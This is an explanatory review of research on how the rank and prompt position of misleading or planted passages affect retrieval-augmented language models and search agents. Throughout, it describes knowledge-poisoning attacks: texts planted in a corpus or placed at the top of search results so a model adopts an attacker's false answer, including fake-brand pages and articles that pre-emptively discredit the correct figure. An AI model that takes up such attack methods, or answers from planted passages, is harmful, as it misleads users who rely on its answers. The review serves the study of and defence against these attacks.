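# How the rank of misleading retrieved passages affects language model answers

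## How a ranked list of passages becomes a prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant passages in an outside collection and gives them to a language model together with the user's question. Anthropic describes this as appending the retrieved information to the user's prompt. Developers use RAG because a model's training data stop at some date and leave out most private records.

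The method makes the answer depend on the retrieved passages, and some of those will be wrong. A misleading passage is any retrieved passage that supports a wrong answer, whether by accident or by design. Retrievers return passages in ranked order, best match first. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether a misleading passage does more damage at the top of the list than at the bottom. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because "top" means different things at different points between the search and the answer.

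### From collection to answer

A RAG system starts with a collection of texts, usually cut into short passages. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) cut a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it. A dense retriever converts the question and each passage into vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then measures how close the vectors are. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage T for a question Q as

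S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the two vectors and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. A sparse retriever, of which BM25 is the standard example, scores passages by the words they share with the question. Sorting the passages by score gives the ranked list. A passage's rank is its place in that list, with rank 1 at the top, though some papers start counting at 0.

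Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the initial results. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) reranked the top 25 passages. After reranking, a system keeps only the top k passages, where k is commonly 5 or 10. Cuconasu and colleagues saw little reason to use a larger k, since longer lists mostly added irrelevant passages.

Finally, the system inserts the k passages and the question into a template, a fixed text with slots, and the model completes it with an answer. The template that Dekel and colleagues used includes the text of the passages but not their retrieval scores, so the model receives information about rank only through the order of the passages.

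That describes a single pass. LangChain, which makes tools for building these systems, distinguishes a RAG chain, which always retrieves once and answers in one model call, from a RAG agent, which calls a search tool when needed. A fuller search agent issues its own searches, chooses which pages to read and writes an answer over several steps. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, gave their agents ten results per search, each with only a title, a snippet and a domain name, and an agent had to request an article to read it in full. In that setup, rank can affect the answer before an article's text enters the prompt, by influencing which articles the agent opens. Rank is also separate from timing, since a false page at any rank may appear early in the agent's research or just before it writes its conclusions.

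### Three meanings of "top"

Suppose a user asks what year the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, and a retriever returns five passages. Four of them, A to D, give the correct year, 1940. The fifth, F, comes from a travel site and mistakenly gives 1942. The retriever ranks F first because it closely matches the wording of the question, followed by A, B, C and D.

F is now at the top of the list. It will also be at the top of the prompt if the system keeps the retriever's order. Whether F is next to the question, another place one might expect the most important passage, depends on both the order of the passages and the template.

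A common kind of template puts the passages first and the question after them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the technical report containing the appendices to Zou and colleagues' paper, prints a template with instructions first, then passages, then the question. Dekel and colleagues adapted it and kept that order. LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* shows that this widely used RAG library also puts the passages before the question in its default question-answering template. For inputs of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the documents near the top of the prompt, above the query.

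With such a template, a system that keeps the retrieval order puts the lowest-scoring passage next to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues call this order "sequential" and compare it with an inverse order, which puts the top-ranked passage next to the question. The table shows F's position in both orders when the retriever ranks it first and when it is fifth, behind A to D.

| Rank of F | Order in the prompt | What the model reads | Where F stands |
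|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval order | F, A, B, C, D, question | First, farthest from the question |
| 1 | Inverse order | D, C, B, A, F, question | Last passage, beside the question |
| 5 | Retrieval order | A, B, C, D, F, question | Last passage, beside the question |
| 5 | Inverse order | F, D, C, B, A, question | First, farthest from the question |

F's prompt position, meaning its place in the text the model reads, is the same at rank 1 in retrieval order as at rank 5 in inverse order. So if an experiment finds that the passage beside the question does the most harm, that passage is the lowest-ranked in one system and the highest-ranked in another. Position bias is a change in a passage's influence that is due only to its position in the prompt, so it shows how rank matters only if we know how the system orders ranked passages in the prompt.

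Templates also vary within a single product. LlamaIndex has a second default template for revising an earlier answer using new passages. Its plain-text version puts the question first, then the earlier answer, then the passages. With passages in retrieval order, F at rank 1 would be both the first passage and the one closest to the question. The version for chat models puts the passages before the question.

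### Mistakes, distractors and planted passages

F is an ordinary mistake, but a passage can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the retriever had returned a page about the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950. The page is about the right place and contains a year, so a model might well answer "1950". Researchers use the term distractor for a passage that is related to the question but does not contain the answer. A distractor is hard if it often leads the model to a wrong answer and weak if it rarely does.

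In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to generate several kinds of distractor. Some passages discuss a related topic, as the page on the replacement bridge does. Others put the question in a hypothetical setting where the answer would be different, or give a wrong answer with a warning that it is uncertain. Others state a wrong answer in order to deny it. For example, a careless reader could take the wrong year from "It is a common misconception that the bridge fell in 1942."

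An adversarial passage is one that somebody has written or altered to change the answer. It may look exactly like F, but its author chose the false answer in advance and had a reason to make sure the retriever would find the passage.

Zou and colleagues made this threat well known with PoisonedRAG. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages or setting up websites. The retriever must select each text for the chosen question, and the text must lead the model to the false answer once it is in the prompt. With five such texts per question in collections of millions, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time. When the attacker had no access to the retriever, the attack on PaLM 2 succeeded 97 percent of the time on Natural Questions, 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS-MARCO, which are standard sets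 of test questions. The models in the study, which also included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

The headline figure carries almost no information about rank because false passages held nearly every position. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions 96 percent of the passages the model saw were false. In a more useful experiment in the technical report, Zou and colleagues varied the number of false passages among the five, but not their order. On Natural Questions, one false passage produced the attacker's answer for 48 percent of questions, two for 76 percent and five for all of them. They also describe a failed attack in which one retrieved passage credited the carol "What Child Is This?" to John Newton, another gave the true author, William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix.

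Later studies have made the attacker's task harder. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question. Dekel and colleagues put a single false document into a retrieved set of five and tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, a larger and more recent model than most in the PoisonedRAG study. With its attention mechanism unmodified, the model gave the attacker's answer for 59 percent of the questions in HotpotQA and 39 percent of those in Natural Questions. Rank could matter most when only one passage is false, because that passage must compete with true ones.

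### Placing the passage by hand or leaving it to the retriever

Experimenters can expose a model to a false passage in two ways, which Dekel and colleagues call in-set and in-corpus. In an in-set experiment, the researcher puts the passage directly into the retrieved set at a chosen position. In an in-corpus experiment, the researcher adds the passage to the collection, and the retriever determines whether it appears and at what rank.

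The designs measure different things, because only the in-corpus success rate depends on whether the retriever finds the planted passage. Suppose there are 100 questions with one planted passage each. The retriever brings the planted passage into the top five for 80 of them, and the model gives the false answer in half of those cases. The success rate would be 40 percent in an in-corpus experiment. In an in-set experiment with the same model and passages, it would be about 50 percent, because the planted passage is always in the prompt. A better retriever or a different way of writing the passages could change the in-corpus rate even if the model responded to the passages in the same way.

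The in-set design is much better for isolating the effect of position, because the researcher can move the same passage from slot to slot and hold everything else fixed. It is less realistic, because in a working system the retriever ranks passages by their content, so adversarial passages may reach the top far more often than they would by chance. Dekel and colleagues used both designs. In their main in-set tests with one false document, they put it closest to the question, where a system that keeps the retrieval order would put the lowest-ranked passage.

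Shah and Ozgur's design for search agents falls somewhere between the two. They ran an ordinary retriever, then put one false article at the top of the first set of results. This fixed the article's rank, but the agent still chose whether to open it.

### What the measures count

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Dekel and colleagues check whether the output contains the right answer as a string. Cuconasu and colleagues have another language model judge whether the output means the same thing as the right answer.

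Attack success rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer the adversarial passage was meant to produce. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, but only the target answer raises attack success rate. In the bridge example, suppose F is a planted passage with the target answer 1942, and the prompt also contains the page on the replacement bridge. A model that answers "1942" fails on both measures. A model that answers "1950" or "I don't know" fails only on accuracy, because it hasn't taken its answer from F. A false passage can therefore lower accuracy by confusing the model or making it abstain, without the model accepting the false claim. Zou and colleagues' template explicitly allows the model to answer "I don't know", while Dekel and colleagues' version leaves that option out.

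String matching can also count a good answer as a successful attack. "The bridge fell in 1940, although one travel site gives 1942" contains both years, so a program that searches for strings will score it as both correct and a successful attack. This may not matter much for short answers. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions by hand, the success rate went from 97 percent to 92. It can matter a lot for models that write more. In one of Dekel and colleagues' tests, a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, reached 80 percent accuracy on the TriviaQA questions while the attack success rate was 81 percent. At least 61 percent of its outputs must therefore have contained both the right answer and the false one, and string matching doesn't show which one the model endorsed.

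Adoption is a stricter notion, in which a model states a false claim as its own conclusion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured adoption in agents that write long research reports. Their rate is the percentage of valid, completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. Reports that only mention, quote or refute it do not count. A language model judges whether each report endorses the conclusion, so the rate's accuracy depends on how well that model judges.

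The distracting effect is a measure of the passage and needs no attacker. Amiraz and colleagues give a model one question and one passage that lacks the answer, and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not help. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that it fails to abstain:

DE = 1 − P(no response | question, passage)

A score near 1 means the model nearly always answers when given the passage. Cuconasu and colleagues call a passage with a score above 0.8 a hard distractor and one with a score below 0.2 a weak distractor. They apply the same formula to a whole set of passages to see what changes when a hard distractor moves within it. The score counts any answer, whatever it is. Given only the page on the replacement bridge, a model that replies "1940" from memory raises the score as much as one that replies "1950". Because of this, Amiraz and colleagues use the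 scores to compare passages for the same question.

### Three views of rank

One view is that a false passage does the most harm as the top result. The most striking evidence comes from Shah and Ozgur's tests, where a single false article in first place cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. A second view is that false passages do the most harm at either end of the prompt, because models tend to use text at the beginning and end more than text in the middle. Cuconasu and colleagues found this U-shaped curve for distractors as well as for useful passages. A third view is that rank hardly matters once the system has retrieved the passage. Zhu and colleagues draw this conclusion from their adoption rates, which were 66.2 percent with false documents at the front of the search results, 65.5 percent with them spread through the list and 64.5 percent with them at the back.

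## The case that a misleading top result does the most harm

People who plant false content online want it at the top of the search results. In March 2026 China Central Television exposed companies that posted fake reviews and, within hours, got an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants. Luo and Chen (2026) describe this trade, known as generative engine optimization, in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*. They collected search results for 225 consumer queries and checked who could publish on each site. At least 52 percent of the pages at rank 1 came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone can post, compared with 25 percent at rank 2 and 19 percent from rank 4 down.

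Ranking first could make a false page more likely to mislead a search agent. The agent sees that page's title and snippet first. It may open the page first and stop there, without reading anything that contradicts it. Or it may read several pages and still accept the first one's claim, because it takes a high rank as a sign that a page is relevant or reliable. Shah and Ozgur call this over-reliance on top results "positional anchoring" and offer it as a hypothesis to explain their findings.

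### The Synthetic Web benchmark

To control everything an agent could find, Shah and Ozgur generated four fictional webs with about 20 sites each and thousands of articles in all. They gave 43 percent of the sites low credibility. They wrote 587 questions with exact answers. To make sure that agents had to search, they dropped any question that a strong model answered correctly without tools.

Six models answered every question ten times in each of two conditions. The standard condition used ordinary search results, and the adversarial condition added a false article written to fit the question's topic at the top of the first search's results. The true articles stayed available, and the models could use their tools for up to 100 rounds. The prompt included a warning that some sources might be unreliable and advice to check them against each other.

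| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, false article first | Average tool calls, standard | Average tool calls, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows don't show the effect of false articles, because those models hardly ever used a tool. The other four models lost 23 to 47 percentage points. They searched and read about as much as before, even though they now had a conflict between sources to resolve.

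In one of Shah and Ozgur's examples, the question is about the maximum penalty under a fictional law. Four articles on separate sites give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up study and describes the lower figure as a common error. GPT-4o searched once, opened the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. Since the top result did not keep GPT-5 from finding the correct figure in those runs, a false article that discredits the correct figure in advance might also mislead a model from a lower rank.

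The tool counts also give reason to doubt that agents simply open the top page and stop. An agent needs one call to search and another to open an article. If the averages include both kinds of call, GPT-4o can have searched and opened an article in at most about half of its adversarial runs. When it searched without opening anything, the planted article could influence it only through its entry in the results.

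The models remained confident when they were wrong. Shah and Ozgur measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In the adversarial condition, it rose from 0.30 to 0.64 for GPT-5, from 0.19 to 0.48 for o3, from 0.34 to 0.65 for o1 and from 0.51 to 0.73 for GPT-4o. If GPT-5 was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence in that condition averaged about 82 percent, while its accuracy was 18 percent.

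People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the four worlds, they scored 98 percent in the standard condition and 93 percent in the adversarial one. They did not know which condition they were in, but the instructions warned them that some articles might be plausible but false. Shah and Ozgur present this as a check that the questions are solvable and say a proper comparison of people with models would need a larger study.

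All six models date from 2024 and 2025, but results from *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, suggest that newer models do not resist misleading documents any better. Adding a single misleading document lowered the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7 to 15.7 percent.

### What is missing from the comparison

Both results compare answers with and without the false document, so neither shows that the top rank is the worst place for it. Shah and Ozgur report no condition with the planted article at rank 5 or 10. GPT-5's 47-point loss therefore combines the effect of having a persuasive false article in the results at all with the effect of ranking it first.

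Suppose the researchers had put the same article at rank 10 and GPT-5 had scored 20 percent. Rank would then explain about 2 points of the loss. If GPT-5 had scored 60 percent, rank would explain nearly all of it. The published figures are compatible with either outcome. They justify the claim that controlling the top result is enough to mislead these models, which is worrying in itself, but they don't establish whether controlling the tenth result would also be enough. Researchers can change the planted article's rank in the benchmark, so this would be a fairly easy experiment to run.

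The standard condition offers very weak evidence that rank matters. Some of the ordinary articles also contained false claims, and GPT-5 still got 65 percent of the questions right. But those articles may not have addressed the question or appeared in the results at all.

### One fake brand at each rank

Luo and Chen did test lower ranks, but for shopping recommendations, which have no single correct answer. For each query, they took ten real pages from a web search, replaced the most prominent brand on the top three pages with an invented one, and asked a model for recommendations, usually five. They counted the model as fooled if the invented brand appeared in its final answer.

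The average across 12 models was 43 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did best at 13 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 at 21 and o4-mini at 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell between 40 and 50 percent. The six models with downloadable weights ranged from 31 percent for Qwen3.6-27B to 74 percent for Ministral-3R. The models put the invented brand first in their lists in 24 percent of all cases.

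Like the Synthetic Web, this main test can't isolate the effect of rank, because the false pages always held the top three ranks. But Luo and Chen also altered one page at a time, at every rank from 1 to 10. They tested the six downloadable models this way on 45 electronics and appliance products. The table gives the percentage of products for which each model recommended the invented brand.

| Model | Rank 1 only | Highest rate at any single rank from 2 to 9 | Rank 10 only | Top three together |
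|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 4 | 2 | 36 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27 | 13 | 4 | 58 |
| Ministral-3R | 27 | 11 | 4 | 64 |

On average, a false page succeeded 13 percent of the time at rank 1 and about 3 percent at rank 10. This is the best direct evidence that a misleading page does more harm at the top than at the bottom. But GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R account for about two thirds of the successes at rank 1, and two of the Qwen models show no effect of rank. False pages succeeded far more often with those two when three pages carried the invented brand, so repetition affected them more than first place did.

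The choice of products may also have lowered the figures. In the main test, misleading pages swayed models less often on electronics and appliances than on most other categories, averaging 23 to 31 percent, compared with 82 percent for restaurants. A single low-ranked page might do more damage in categories where models can name fewer real brands.

A more serious problem is that Luo and Chen altered whichever page the search engine had put at each rank, instead of moving the same page between ranks. The pages at ranks 1 and 10 therefore differ in content as well as position, and the rank 1 page is much more likely to come from a forum or blog.

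Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They kept the text of all ten pages, with three still false, but sorted the pages by type of publisher, which tended to move the false ones down. The six models were fooled in 42 percent of cases, down from 50 percent, so order alone made a modest difference. All ten pages were in a single prompt ahead of the question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being top of the list from the effect of being first in the prompt.

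### First place against second place

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the effect of rank in agent search by reordering the same documents. An agent's first search returned three short documents about a fictional world. One supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer and one was neutral. The experimenters swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. Each agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

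For all ten models, the measured rate of wrong answers was higher when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with Claude Opus 5 at 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.5. It was statistically clear for nine of the models. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the true rate rose or fell.

Records of which documents the agents opened support both mechanisms proposed for the top result's effect. When the wrong document ranked first, Claude Opus 5 did not open the right one in 142 of 200 trials, and it gave the wrong answer in 43 percent of those. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials but still gave the wrong answer in 69 percent of them.

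Xiao and Yu also gave the models five documents in full, with no searching. In this test, putting a wrong document first made almost no difference for nine of the ten models. The balance of right and wrong documents also changed, so the result doesn't show that rank in search results matters and position in the prompt does not. Three of the five documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one, whereas the results page had one of each. Rank may have worked as a tie-breaker between documents that, at about 17 words each, gave an agent little else to judge by.

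The experiment also compares only first place with second. Zhu and colleagues compared positions across the whole list and found little difference, as did *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026).

Agents also do not always open the top result. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put a page containing the correct answer at rank 1 of an agent's first results. They tested two models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on about 25 questions each, and the agents often did not open that page. Each result came with a 500-character preview, so the agents could choose by content as well as rank.

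### People and ranked results

*The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues, 2017) reports an older experiment on people that varied the rank of false results separately from their number. Sixty participants were asked whether ten medical treatments work, such as cinnamon for diabetes. For eight of the treatments, they saw a page of ten search results. Either eight or two of the results were correct, and the first correct one was at rank 1 or rank 3.

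The share of correct results had a large effect. Participants answered 65 percent of questions correctly when most results were correct and 23 percent when most were wrong, compared with 43 percent when they saw no results at all. The effect of rank on accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). When most results were correct, accuracy was 70 percent with a correct result first and 59 percent with two wrong ones at the top. When most were wrong, it was 23 percent either way. The effect of rank on harmful decisions, meaning answers opposite to the truth, came closer to significance (p = 0.06). The experiment did not test what happens when the wrong results are all at the bottom.

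Rank did seem to change what people read. In *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) analyzed the clicks from the same experiment. When most results were correct, putting two wrong ones at the top raised the average number of wrong documents opened from 0.62 to 1.07 and more than doubled the time spent on them.

But the last document a person opened predicted the decision better than the first did. Depending on the mix of results, accuracy was 8 or 9 points lower when the first document was wrong and 15 or 23 points lower when the last one was. The last document may not have changed anyone's mind, though, because participants chose when to stop, and some may have stopped on reaching a page that agreed with what they already believed. Abualsaud and Smucker could not rule this out because Pogacar and colleagues had not recorded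 participants' prior beliefs.

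## The case that the two ends of the prompt do the most harm

If models use information at the start and end of a prompt more than information in the middle, whether it is true or false, a misleading passage should do the most harm when it comes first or last and the least somewhere in between. Rank would then matter only because it determines where a passage appears in the prompt, and the lowest-ranked result could be as harmful as the top one.

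The idea that misleading passages do the most harm at the two ends of the prompt comes from experiments on correct passages. Cuconasu and colleagues describe their 2025 study as the first to systematically examine how position changes the effect of distracting passages.

### The U-shaped curve

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and at least ten passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. For the Tacoma Narrows question, the passage with the year 1940 would come at the start of one prompt, in the middle of another and at the end of a third. Accuracy was highest when the passage was near either end, so a graph of accuracy against position forms a U. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test on newer models, reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy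 fell by more than 20 points when the passage was in the middle.

According to Dekel and colleagues, *The Power of Noise*, a 2024 paper by Florin Cuconasu and others, found that RAG systems were more accurate with the correct passage next to the question than with it anywhere else. Liu and colleagues also found an advantage for the last passage before the question, but they found one for the first passage too. In a system that keeps the retrieval order and puts the question last, the first passage is the top result, so the two papers disagree about whether the top result has any advantage.

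### Newer models and harder distractors

Later studies found that the shape of the curve depends on the model. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025), Hutter, Rau and colleagues put the correct passage at every position among 5 or 10 passages. They filled the remaining places with either random text from Wikipedia or passages that a search for the question had returned but that did not contain the answer. The table shows how much performance on Natural Questions changed when the correct passage moved between the first and last of five places.

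| Model | Better place among related passages | Change among random passages | Change among related passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First | 1.16% | 12.45% |
| Solar 10.7B | First | 1.34% | 2.72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Last | 1.95% | 6.81% |

Llama 2, Solar and Mixtral had no significant position bias when the other passages were random. When the other passages were related, Llama 2 and Solar did better with the answer at the start, and Mixtral did better with it at the end. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Llama 2 with five passages did better when the answer was in any of the three middle places than at either end. These models date from around 2023, and the effects were smaller with ten passages than with five.

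Li and colleagues tested eight newer models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. Each prompt contained 20 passages, with the correct one in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was shallow. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model and ranged from 2.1 points (GPT-5.2) to 3.5 points for the others. With 500 questions per position, a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance, especially since the best of five results will nearly always be higher than the worst. The curve was even flatter when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

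The drop from a 20-point gap to a 2-point gap may overstate the improvement, because Liu and colleagues surrounded the correct passage with related passages from a retriever, while Li and colleagues used passages chosen at random. Hutter and colleagues found that random passages can hide a model's position bias almost completely. Newer models are probably less sensitive to position, since even among random passages the smallest model in the 2026 study had a larger gap than the rest. But that study's test can't show how GPT-5.2 would do among 19 passages that nearly answer the question.

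Other replications disagree. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used questions that require several facts and got the best answers with the relevant passages at the end and the worst with them in the middle. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that systems that answer questions about images favor the start instead. Some of these differences may come from the choice of test questions. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproduction study, found that small sets of questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. Its results also varied with the model and the quality of the retriever, and conclusions from idealized setups did not always hold in realistic ones.

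### Moving a distractor through the prompt

Even a reliable U-shaped curve for correct passages would not prove that false passages follow the same curve. To resist a false passage, the model has to detect an error rather than just find an answer, and it might do that more easily in the parts of the prompt it attends to most. In that case, a false passage would do the least harm at the ends of the prompt.

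Cuconasu and colleagues tested the effect of position with 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set about little-known people and things. They put one hard distractor among four weak ones and tested it in each of the five positions. None of the passages contained the answer, so the model should have abstained. Qwen 2.5 7B answered anyway in 36 to 44 percent of cases with the hard distractor at either end, and in 28 to 34 percent with it in one of the three middle positions. It answered most often when the hard distractor was last, beside the question, second most often when it was first, and least often when it was third.

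The curve for distractors resembles the curve for correct passages, but the other passages in the prompt seem to have mattered more than position. A hard distractor drew an answer more than 80 percent of the time by itself, but at most 44 percent of the time with four weak distractors around it.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Cuconasu and colleagues ran another experiment in which one passage did contain the answer. They moved this passage through the prompt, with either no hard distractor or one in third or fifth place. Weak distractors filled the remaining places. The table gives Qwen's accuracy in percent.

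| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.80 | 79.00 | 79.20 | 79.93 | 82.73 |
| In 3rd place | 75.13 | 73.80 | – | 72.40 | 76.73 |
| In 5th place | 72.87 | 71.53 | 71.60 | 73.20 | – |

With the relevant passage at the start and only weak distractors after it, Qwen answered 80.80 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.13 percent with a hard distractor in third place, and to 72.87 percent when that distractor was moved to the end, next to the question. About 5.7 points of the loss came from having a hard distractor in the prompt at all, and another 2.3 from moving it to the end.

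The second column shows almost the same difference, but the fourth reverses it. With the relevant passage in fourth place, accuracy was 72.40 percent with the hard distractor third and 73.20 percent with it fifth. That difference is about 12 questions out of 1,500, so it may be chance. Across the three columns where both comparisons are possible, accuracy averaged 79.9 percent without a hard distractor, 73.8 percent with one in third place and 72.5 percent with one in fifth. Position therefore accounts for a little over 1 point of the roughly 7-point loss.

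The table also covers only half of the claim. The hard distractor is never first, so these results compare the end of the prompt with the middle and don't show accuracy when the distractor is at the start. The only evidence in these tests that the start is harmful is the higher distracting effect.

The paper illustrates the effect of position with a question about when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The second passage in the prompt gives the correct answer, 2002, when Salt Lake City hosted the Winter Games. A hard distractor is accurate but misleading because it lists only the Summer Games held in the country, ending with Atlanta in 1996. Qwen answered 1996 when the distractor was the fifth passage, but 2002 when the researchers moved it to third.

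Qwen had the strongest position bias of the four models in the study. The other three, all from the Llama 3 family, were less sensitive to the position of the correct passage, but the distracting effect generally followed a U-shaped curve for them too. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that memory may explain part of the difference. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answered 92 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any passages, and a model that has memorized the answer can give it wherever the correct passage is. Experiments on the position of the correct passage may therefore underestimate position bias in models that have memorized many answers.

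### One planted passage at the start, the end or a random place

Dekel and colleagues ran a similar test, placing one adversarial passage at the start of the retrieved set, at the end beside the question, or at a random place. They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three retrievers, and sets of 5 and 10 passages, which makes 18 configurations for each position. The table averages the attack success rates for each model with its ordinary attention mechanism.

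| Model | At the end, beside the question | At the start | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 48.5% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.3% | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| All 18 configurations | 54.6% | 52.6% | 50.1% |

Comparing the ends with a random position understates how much they differ from the middle, because a random position is sometimes the first or the last. With five passages, success averaged 57 percent at the end, 55 at the start and 53 at random. If each of the five positions was equally likely in the random condition, the three middle positions must have averaged about 51 percent. With ten passages, the same calculation gives about 46 percent for the middle, against 52 at the end and 50 at the start. Success with a deliberately false passage therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with the ends about 4 to 6 points above the middle.

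Dekel and colleagues put more emphasis on the end. They write that attacks succeeded more often there than at the start or at a random place "in the vast majority of cases". This is accurate for the random place, since the end had the higher rate in 16 of the 18 configurations. It is too strong for the start, since the end had the higher rate in only 10 configurations, the start had the higher rate in 4, and the two tied in 4. Their claim also covers a version of the models with a modified attention mechanism, which they propose as a defense. With that version, the end had a higher rate than the start in 13 of 18 configurations.

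Mistral accounts for most of the difference between the ends. In all six of its configurations, it gave the attacker's answer more often when the passage was at the end than at the start, by 4.7 points on average. The average difference was 1 point for Llama and close to zero for Qwen. A rate near 50 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 1-point difference in a single configuration could easily be due to chance.

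Mistral's accuracy also fell further when the false passage was at the end of the prompt, beside the question. It answered about 23 percent of questions correctly with the passage there and 30 percent with it at the start, and the end was worse in every configuration. Dekel and colleagues see no consistent or substantial differences in accuracy between the three positions, which seems right for Llama but not for Mistral.

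These results are probably the best evidence for the view, because the researchers set the position of a planted passage among ordinary search results. But the effect is modest. A single false passage misled the model about half the time wherever it was, so moving it to the middle of the prompt would give little protection.

### How much influence each position has

If a question has a correct answer, a model may reject a false passage because it learned the correct answer in training. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using questions with no single correct answer. In the political test, the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 200 questions, such as one on the effects of animal agriculture. The researchers controlled whether the passage at each position leaned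 left or right and measured how the answers changed.

They scored the leaning of the passages and of the answers on a scale from −1, where every one leans left, to 1, where every one leans right. The relationship between them was close to a weighted sum:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L + ε

Here R is the average leaning of the answers, E₁ is the average leaning of the passages in first place, E₂ is the same for second place, and so on. L is the model's own leaning, and ε is what the formula doesn't predict. Each weight, from w₁ to w_k, measures how strongly the answers follow the passage in that place, so the weights are the part of the formula that shows the effect of position.

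Suppose a model reads three passages, weighted 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 by position, and leans slightly left without them (L = −0.1). One passage leans right and the other two lean left. If the right-leaning passage comes first, R is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the model chooses the right-leaning answer 55 percent of the time, assuming it never refuses. If that passage comes in the middle, R is −0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.7, and the share falls to 15 percent. If it comes last, the share is 25 percent.

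Zhao and colleagues estimated the real weights by trying many combinations (243 for sets of five passages). On political questions, the formula explained 90 to 99 percent of the variation in combinations it had not been fitted to. They also tested gender by having the model choose between a man and a woman who both fitted a description such as "philosopher". The formula worked less well there for larger sets, explaining only 40 percent of the variation for Gemma with five passages. The table shows where the weights were largest.

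| Model | Political questions | Gender questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early places | Early places |
| Gemma 2 9B | Early places | Fairly even |
| Mistral 7B | Early and late places | Fairly even |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fairly even | Late places |

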